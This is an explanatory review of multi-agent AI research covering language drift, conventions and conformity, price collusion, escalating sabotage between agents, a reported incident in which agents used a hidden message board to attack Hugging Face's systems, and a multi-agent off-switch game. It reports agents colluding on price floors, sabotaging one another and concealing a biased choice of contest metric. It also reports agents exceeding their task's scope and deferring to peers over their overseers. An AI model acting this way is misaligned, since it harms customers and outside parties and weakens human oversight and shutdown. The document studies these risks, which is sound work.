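The table gives BLEU scores against human translations. The language model in these runs learned from Wikipedia articles.

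| Training after the translated talks | English messages | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both agents, with grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both agents, with language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both agents, with both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the agents were trained on task reward alone, the German improved while the English lost more than half its score. One English message described an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black", yet the German agent still wrote about an older man. One pair of agents also settled on "punk" for "child", using it in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct English had "child", although none of the training data connected the two words.

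The language model did most to restore grammar, and grounding restored more of the meaning. Lee and colleagues saw no swaps like "punk" in agents trained with both. With a language model trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to where it started.

The German scores also rose, which would be surprising if using English only made the agents' task harder. The researchers suggest that the extra terms leave fewer possible codes to search. However, grounding needs pictures, and it's hard to see what would replace them for a phone number or a lowest acceptable price.

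### Teaching a fresh student

Lu and colleagues wanted a remedy that doesn't need pictures or a continuing supply of human examples. They drew on research into how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner that hears only a limited number of examples picks up the regular patterns more easily than the oddities, so the oddities tend to disappear.

Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with a speaker and a listener that have learned from human data. These are the first students. It then works as follows:

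1. Copy both students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for task reward for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages about a set of situations, and train the student speaker to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to do the task with its messages.
5. Make new teachers from these students and repeat until the task score stops improving or the steps run out.

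The student starts each round with what it learned in earlier rounds, which is why Lu and colleagues call the process "seeded".

In the French-English-German game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Freezing the French agent also preserved the English score but raised the German score by only 5.3 points.

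Mixing in human examples involved a trade-off between improving the German and keeping the English from drifting. With a weight of 0.1 on those examples, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift. Compared with seeded iterated learning, they gave English scores up to 1.2 points higher but German scores 0.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively.

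Tests mostly supported this explanation. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable under an ordinary language model than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped making new students partway through but continued joint training, the English score fell sharply. The method therefore has to run for as long as the agents train for reward. The length of each stage also matters. In a simpler game with invented objects, teachers that trained for too long had already drifted by the time the students copied them.

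The method preserves regularity better than meaning. The English became more probable during training, but a program that matched messages to images did no better than at the start. The method also had trouble with rare words. A consistent swap such as "punk" for "child" could survive the copying, since it is as regular as the English it replaces. The main protection against such swaps is probably the short time each teacher has to develop them.

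### Is there a limit to drift?

Language models can drift even without a partner. Many write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering a question. Developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) argues that this leaves the reasoning free to drift as agents' messages do. The paper also gives a mild example of drifted prose in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

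They define a model's drift as its KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a question and $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove three things about this quantity. Reinforcement learning from final answers puts no upper limit on it. Supervised training on a fixed collection of examples does. And for any limit $\epsilon$ on drift, some larger limit $\delta$ allows a higher expected reward:

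$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal{R}(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

The proof that there is no upper limit constructs an extreme case. For each question, take the reasoning that people would be least likely to write and attach the best answer. Let $\pi^*$ be a model that always produces this text, and mix it with the original model:

$$\pi_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0+\frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

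The expected reward never falls as $n$ grows, so the sequence meets the paper's definition of a training run. But the probability of everything else people might write shrinks towards zero, and the drift grows without limit.

The proof about reward uses the fact that the best possible model gives only the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, and the KL divergence is infinite whenever a model assigns zero probability to something people might write. The best model therefore has infinite drift, and any model with finite drift can gain a little reward by moving towards it.

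### Testing the premises

The conclusion about reward depends heavily on this way of measuring drift. Suppose people answer a question in one clear sentence and get it right nine times in ten. A model writes the same sentences but is right with probability $q$. Its drift is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{q}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{1-q}$$

This measure of drift is 0 when the model is right 90% of the time, 0.14 at 99% and 1.06 at 99.9999%, and it becomes infinite if the model is never wrong. By this measure, a model drifts when it stops making the mistakes people make, even though every sentence is still readable.

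Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that it still counts because, on a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that reasoned as people do but gave correct answers would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. That concern is fair, but the proofs also assume that people have some chance of writing any text, including correct reasoning. A model could learn to write only correct reasoning, and its drift would be large by the definition even though people could follow every step.

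The result about unlimited drift is sound, but it shows only that such drift is possible. Any sequence of models whose reward never falls counts as a training run, even if no real algorithm would produce it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this kind of training permits drift but does not by itself cause it, and they cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. The theorem also doesn't cover training with a KL penalty, because the penalty changes the objective.

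Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that, in practice, a model's language drifts when training requires it to discover how to do a novel task, though this is not part of their proofs. When the model can already do the task, training only has to make its existing behaviour more frequent.

Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on school mathematics problems, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with rewards for correct answers and five times on worked solutions. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they gave other small models part of it without the question and had them predict the answer it was leading to. Llama and Gemma, which could barely solve the problems at first, wrote reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Qwen, which could already solve many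 of them, showed almost no difference. These results held when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

The results fit the hypothesis, but the experiment covered only three models, which differed in other ways besides how new the task was to them. The readers were small language models, not people. The experiment also didn't test whether limiting drift lowers reward. On that point, Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing the mixing made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

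The translators' German improved when Lee and colleagues restricted the English. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares the best possible models under each limit. Real training finds only some of the possible models, and a restriction can steer it towards better ones. The theorem also does not give the size of the loss. In the example above, the best reward within a drift of 1.06 is already within one part in a million of the maximum.

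### From one model to two

In a pair of agents, the speaker's message plays the role that reasoning plays in a single model, and the listener's action earns the reward. If the listener is fixed, the speaker has to keep its messages readable to the listener. A single model's reasoning has no such outside reader, so the argument for unlimited drift is weaker for a pair with a fixed listener than for a single model.

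If both agents learn and share a reward, the argument largely carries over. The speaker could assign an unlikely string of words to each situation it needs to distinguish, and the listener could learn what each string means. The pair would need enough different strings, but none would have to be English. Sullivan and Koller don't prove this extension of their construction, and like the original, it doesn't show that training would lead to such a code. The direct evidence about two learners in the experiments above comes from much smaller networks, whose English deteriorated badly but didn't disappear.

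Supervised training protects a pair of agents from drift less well than the theorem might suggest, because the upper limit on drift depends on a fixed set of examples. In seeded iterated learning, a new teacher supplies the examples in every round, so if the teachers drift, the limit changes too.

In another test, which may matter more for pairs, Sullivan and Koller trained copies of a model separately, from the same starting point and on the same problems, then had them read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than copies trained on worked solutions, apparently because each had drifted in its own direction. Two models that train together would be under pressure to adapt to each other's changes, but a third copy brought in to monitor them would not have learned to read their messages. Qwen showed the opposite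 result, so this effect too may depend on how much the models have to discover.

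## Conventions, conformity and collusion

Two agents whose language drifts together end up agreeing on what their words mean. Larger groups can also come to agree on a name, an opinion or a price without being instructed to. This agreement can be useful, but it can also harm people outside the group.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none, as when a negotiation breaks down or agents sabotage each other's work. In collusion, agents that are supposed to compete cooperate at others' expense.

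Agents can fail to coordinate even when each one is competent. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

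### Three reasons why agents agree

When all the agents in a group do the same thing, they may have formed a convention by adjusting to each other until they settled on one of several equally good options. They may instead be copies of one model that would each have done the same thing alone. Or they may be colluding, with each agent giving up an immediate gain because of how the others would respond. Experimenters can distinguish these causes by changing one factor at a time.

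| Cause of agreement | If the agents can't observe each other | If the group mixes different models | If one agent departs from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | They choose differently | They can still agree | It loses at once |
| Identical models | They still choose alike | They agree less | The others carry on as before |
| Collusion | It breaks down | It may weaken or survive | It gains until the others retaliate |

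Removing a chat channel is not enough for the first of these tests if the agents can still see each other's actions. Removing the channel also shortens the prompt, which may itself change behaviour. For *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) therefore ran some games with no messages and others with random messages in place of real ones. In single-round games, the agents' choices depended on messages from another agent but not on random ones.

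### Settling on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies conventions with the naming game. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Its prompt doesn't mention a group, so it has no reason to seek agreement beyond its current partner.

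The groups still reached general agreement, by about round 15 for three of the four models. In a version with two letters, agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. A letter with a small lead therefore produces more matches and so keeps more of its users, until every agent uses it.

Groups that could choose from the whole alphabet settled on A. This was hardly a convention, because nearly every agent preferred A before interacting with the others. When the choice was limited to ten letters that didn't include A, individual copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference, but the groups still agreed on a letter.

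Even so, agents settled on some letters more often than others. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting but 56.3% of the time by their third. The model responded differently to mirror-image histories: an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing the model with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

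Group size also affects which convention wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of GPT-4o agents settling on either "White" or "African". Single agents had no preference, but "African" won 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. Chance in the early meetings can sway a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned the other way. To reach these sizes, the researchers simulated the agents using choice probabilities measured in the models, and the results closely matched those of live agents.

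A settled convention can also be easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. With Llama 3, a minority of 2% was enough to switch a group that had settled on the weaker letter, while one convention among Llama 2 agents changed only when the added agents made up 67% of the group. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

### A thousand agents follow the majority

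Agents in the naming game have memory and earn points for matching. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) studies agents with neither. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, "k" or "z". One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again. The researchers kept swapping the two labels at random, so a shared preference for one letter couldn't produce agreement.

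If $N_+$ of the $N$ agents hold one opinion and $N_-$ hold the other, let $m=(N_+-N_-)/N$. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion followed the same curve:

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

The number $\beta$, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, $m$ is 0.2, and an agent adopts that opinion 60% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 83% with $\beta=4$. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms line up in a magnet.

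Larger groups need a stronger majority force to become unanimous. An agent that sees everyone else agree still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at a time. That number is below one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is also the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ falls as the list of opinions gets longer, so at some size it drops below the threshold and agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. The preprint includes only one full run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, so the larger figures depend mostly on the formula.

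Researchers disagree about why $\beta$ falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the fall to perception. In its tests, agents followed a three-to-one majority at every group size but had more trouble identifying a slight majority in a longer list. De Marzo and colleagues found that models could count entries about equally well in short and long lists, and they suspect that the social framing of the prompt causes the fall. If perception is the cause, better models should be able to agree in larger groups. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024.

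None of this shows that 1,000 agents can work together. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place".

Following the majority is harmless when the options are equally good, but it can do harm when one of them is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-up studies. In one, models that always judged the length of a line correctly when alone began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had given them, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges". In the other, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), groups of 50 agents often settled for long periods on positions that went against their members' preferences or safety training, because an early majority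 happened to hold those positions. A few stubborn agents could push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents.

A sceptical moderator may not do much to prevent conformity. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a moderator an initial view opposed to the majority's, but repeated rounds of discussion weakened that view.

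### Thirty copies and one branch name

Agents built on the same model can make the same choices before communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a computer game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

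Agents can hurt their own results by all making the same decision, although choosing the same title is harmless. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their scores.

Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player that defects alone gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Two copies of a model play ten rounds, and both cooperate for the first seven and then defect. Defecting in round eight would earn 5 points against a partner that still cooperated, but because both copies defect, each gets 1 point in that round and in each of the last two. They finish with 24 points each instead of the 30 they would have got by cooperating throughout. Copies that always make the same choice can only get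 3 points or 1 in a round, never 5.

Some decision theorists conclude that an agent facing a near copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues list this as a possible route to cooperation between AI systems. Anthropic's agents defected even though they were similar enough for the argument to apply.

Sameness did even more damage when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. Anthropic asked them to manage queues of jobs and gave them no other way to coordinate. An agent is more likely to get a free slot if it asks more often than the others, so it makes sense for an individual agent to ask constantly. The agents set up programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

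The branch name is the clearest evidence of sameness, because agents that start simultaneously have little chance to influence each other. The queue is weaker evidence, since different models might also have learned to flood it once others did. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with mixed models for either case. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

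### Why a price floor pays

Any of the three causes could lead sellers to charge the same price. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10 per unit, and 100 customers want one unit each. The customers buy from the cheapest seller, split equally between sellers tied for the lowest price, and won't pay more than 20. Prices are whole numbers.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of each other seller |
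|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges 20 | 250 | 250 |
| A charges 19, the others 20 | 900 | 0 |
| Everyone charges 19 | 225 | 225 |
| Everyone charges 18 | 200 | 200 |
| Everyone charges 11 | 25 | 25 |

At a price of 20, seller A can more than triple its profit by cutting its price to 19. The others then have to follow, and sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at 19, 18 and so on. The price cuts stop at 11, because a seller that charges 10 makes no profit. A price floor of 18 would give every seller eight times as much profit as at 11, but customers would pay the higher price.

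A floor needs something to hold it in place, since each seller still gains by breaking it. If the game repeats, the threat of a price war can be enough. Suppose the others respond to any undercutting by charging 11 for good. With the discount factor $\gamma$ from Q-learning, which makes later rewards count for less, staying at 20 is worthwhile if

$$\frac{250}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;900+\frac{25\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

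In theory, sellers can sustain high prices only if they care enough about the future, which here means a $\gamma$ of at least 0.74. This threshold rises with the number of sellers, from 0.65 with three to 0.87 with eight, because each seller's share of the high-price profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this type, each with a wholesale price of 10 and aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

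### Collusion or parallel reasoning?

The agreed floors were collusion by any ordinary definition. The matched prices are harder to judge because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price. The judgment depends on how far above 10 the price was, which Anthropic doesn't say. Even a high price could have arisen without an agreement if each copy had separately worked out that price wars are bad for profits.

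Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work well for AI agents, whose decisions can match because of a common cause, such as shared training. Some researchers avoid the problem by looking only at results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as prices above the competitive level that algorithms produce without being designed to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reach such prices, partly because of concern about price wars. They also found that harmless-looking phrases in the prompt change how high the prices go.

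That definition suits a regulator concerned with what customers pay, but it doesn't identify the cause. The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) help identify it. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. Two copies that cared only about immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price, so the model doesn't simply favour high prices. When one of the copies maximising long-run profit had less access to its rival's past prices, the increase fell to 7%.

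If each seller had arrived at a high price independently, hiding the rival's prices should have made little difference. The drop suggests that sellers were watching each other, as tacit collusion requires. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a seller with less data may also understand the market less well.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides some evidence for the other side. Four agents, each selling a product with a cost of 1, competed for customers who had some loyalty to each product. Each agent would earn 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the most profitable joint price of 2.05. An agent that dropped its price to 1.50 while the rest stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and reduce the others' profits to 0.08 each. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw all the prices from the last 20 periods.

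In markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, the sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, and in markets with four copies of a small Gemini model, they captured 72%. In mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices, but once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Because Gemini rarely punished undercutting, its high prices look more like a default tendency of the model than enforced collusion. The Claude and DeepSeek sellers exploited this by charging a few cents less, and they earned more than Gemini did.

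Both explanations may therefore be right, but for different models. Testing whether the matched prices in Anthropic's game reflect collusion would require forcing one seller to undercut the others and seeing whether they cut their prices and later raised them again. According to Lee, simpler Q-learning sellers have shown this pattern, which economists treat as the mark of tacit collusion.

German petrol stations offer a rough real-world version of the test. Hammond and colleagues report that after stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Lee adds that margins rose when both stations had adopted the software but not when only one had. An algorithm that merely favoured high prices should have raised margins even when only one station used it. These systems were much simpler than language models.

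### Mixing models, making rules

Making agents less alike can reduce collusion, but the effect depends on how they differ. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a patient seller with an impatient one cut the price increase from 22% to 10%, and that pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent cut it to between 2% and 8%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers reduced the increase only when there were at least four. It was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

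In Lee's experiment, markets that mixed models from different companies were on average about as collusive as uniform ones, and only those with one seller from each of four companies were significantly less collusive. Two copies of GPT-5 nano were enough to stop any market from settling, but this didn't necessarily help customers. When every seller was GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above the level that would have maximized the sellers' joint profit.

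Variety also causes problems when agents need to agree. The two driving models failed because they had learned different rules, and a group that needs a shared name for something gains nothing from members with different habits. A company running its own team of agents might want them to share conventions but not make all the same bets.

For problems such as the flooded queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, though whether this works depends on the model and its instructions. A limit of one request a second, for example, would help everyone who uses the queue. But sellers could also use a forum to fix prices, and Anthropic's seller agents needed only three rounds of private messages to agree on a price floor. The people an agreement would harm, or a regulator acting for them, should therefore be able to read it. Even then, agents might hide signals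 in text that looks innocent.

Telling agents not to collude is easy but unreliable. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction affected GPT-5 mini, but Huang and colleagues found that agents kept colluding despite warnings when collusion benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

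Keppo and colleagues also suggest restricting the data that sellers share, since their agents colluded less when one lacked full access to the other's past prices. Private sales records are easier to restrict than a public listings board, where customers also need to see the prices.

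## Conflict and the spread of behaviour between agents

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game could all gain from a price floor, but agents with incompatible instructions can't all succeed. They may keep undoing each other's work, which can lead to escalation, where each agent's response makes the others' next response worse. Agents also influence each other without conflict. A behaviour spreads when an agent copies it from its peers.

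Conflict and the spread of behaviour can both grow or fade. If every act of interference provokes two more, one act leads to eight in the third round of replies, but if only every second act gets a reply, the conflict dies down. Likewise, a behaviour keeps spreading as long as each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one other agent on average.

### Three languages for one program

To study escalation, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. At first, no copy knew the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model and let the copies work for four hours.

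With every model, the agents soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. When an agent finds that its version has been replaced, it restores it, and the agent that made the replacement can easily mistake this for an attack on its own work. All three agents were following ordinary instructions, yet they sabotaged each other more and more aggressively.

Some runs ended by force, when one agent shut the others out. Some ended in passivity, when all but one gave up, and some ended in a truce that all three accepted. Others never settled. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

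The 98% figure is based only on how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better coordinated, since it can also take forceful action sooner.

The agents that stopped fighting had worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. Asking was sensible because the program needed one language and the agents' instructions included no rule for choosing whose to use.

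In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce without leaving the decision to a person. They held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and dropped what their users had asked for. The settlement was peaceful, but one side had concealed its interest and the users had no say.

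All three agents in each run were copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show what Mythos 5 would do against an older model that kept fighting.

### "Peers doing it"

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about how behaviour spreads between agents, though it was not a controlled experiment. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, some agents that were meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for each other. Many agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and 700 in the attack.

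One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that had similar doubts and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

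Such cases show agents citing their peers, but not how often the agents would have acted differently without them. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test would score their work | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
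| Gaining access or credentials for wider use | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

So most agents expected to learn something useful for their own tasks. This finding may understate the influence of peers, because agents could have got the idea from the message board that the attack would be useful. The labels are also uncertain, because they came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

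Agents sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment whose results only the others could use. After its peers urged it to go ahead, it decided that the sacrifice was "rational", partly because it thought its own task was probably already lost. An agent with a good chance of success might have been harder to persuade.

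Agents could also restrain each other. One that wanted to email the owner of a dataset asked the others for their consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent gave up the plan. A few agents refused to join the attack. But none tried to alert a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

It is hard to tell how much agents were influenced by their peers and how much they were already inclined to behave as they did. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that no model had ever solved. Most agents on the board were therefore stuck, and many might have done something similar alone. A direct test would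 give two groups of agents the same tasks and let only one group read the messages. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report such a comparison.

### Training agents to serve as subordinates

OpenAI trains its leading models to split up work by launching subagents that take on parts of a task. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents exchange information through an official tool, and the company believes that their unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, and other agents found the notes and realised they could reply. Rewards then reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share,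 rose sharply.

Anderson adds that OpenAI also considers this training an important reason agents deferred to each other. A subagent earns its reward by doing what another agent asks in a message. On the message board, an agent saw messages of the same form from senders with no authority over it, and it may have responded as it had been trained to.

This is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from records of training. It hasn't reported training two otherwise identical models, one with subagent tasks and one without, to see whether only the first defers. A researcher at the company suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, but their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

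i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three other possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the models may give in to repeated pressure. The human writing they learn from is full of cooperation and sacrifice. Some training also rewards agents for a shared result, which can make it worthwhile for one of them to lose. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses. The agents may also have judged that cooperating was efficient. Eric Wallace of OpenAI, quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), said they reasoned that helping the group "could save everyone time as a whole".

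Anderson notes that copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission across separate runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson would be less worried if subagent training largely explained such behaviour than if agents had learned a general strategy of enlisting others to get rewards. Developers could change subagent training, but many tasks might teach the general strategy.

### Can safe agents make an unsafe group?

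Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from agents to groups. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers mostly judge whether an agent is safe by testing it alone.
2. In a group, what an agent does depends on what the others do, or on what it expects them to do.
3. A group can therefore settle into a pattern in which every agent responds sensibly to the others but none behaves as it would alone.
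4. Some of these patterns are harmful.

If all four hold, testing every member separately does not establish that the group is safe. The first two are fairly uncontroversial. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal example of the third, involving corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and shut it down.

Their starting point is an older game with one agent. The agent has an action in mind that is worth $u$ to people, but it doesn't know $u$. It can act, shut itself off for a value of 0, or wait for a person who knows $u$ to approve the action or switch it off. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives:

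$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 5 because the person approves the good action and blocks the bad one. So the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

People do make mistakes, and the game represents this with a number $\beta$ that is larger for less reliable people. If the agent's belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it prefers to wait exactly when

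$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\sigma=4$ and $\beta=2$, the limit is 4, so an agent waits if it expects the action to be worth 3 and goes ahead if it expects 5. An agent that is more certain, or that trusts the person less, is less willing to wait.

Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for approval or shut off. These are the payoffs to one system, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

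| | Other acts | Other waits | Other shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Waits** | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| **Shuts off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a system on its own, where waiting is best, so each system is individually corrigible. Together they have two Nash equilibria. If both wait, each gets 6. If both act, each gets 3, and neither has a reason to change because a system that waited while the other acted would get 2. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has any equilibrium in which an agent prefers not to wait, and this pair meets that definition.

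Their example proves that the third premise can hold, but it doesn't show that the bad equilibrium is likely. Suppose a system thinks the other will act with probability $p$ and otherwise wait. Acting is better only if

$$3p+4(1-p) \;>\; 2p+6(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above two thirds. Each system would have to be fairly sure of the other's recklessness, and since both do better by waiting, a believable promise to wait would solve the problem. In a crisis between rival countries, of course, such promises may be hard to believe.

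The definition of individual corrigibility is also narrow, as it covers only the case where every other agent has shut off. If waiting were the best choice for each agent whatever the others did, a group of such agents would wait too. The result therefore counts more against testing agents in isolation than against building groups from safe agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already asked what an agent must believe about people to keep deferring to them while an adversary works against it.

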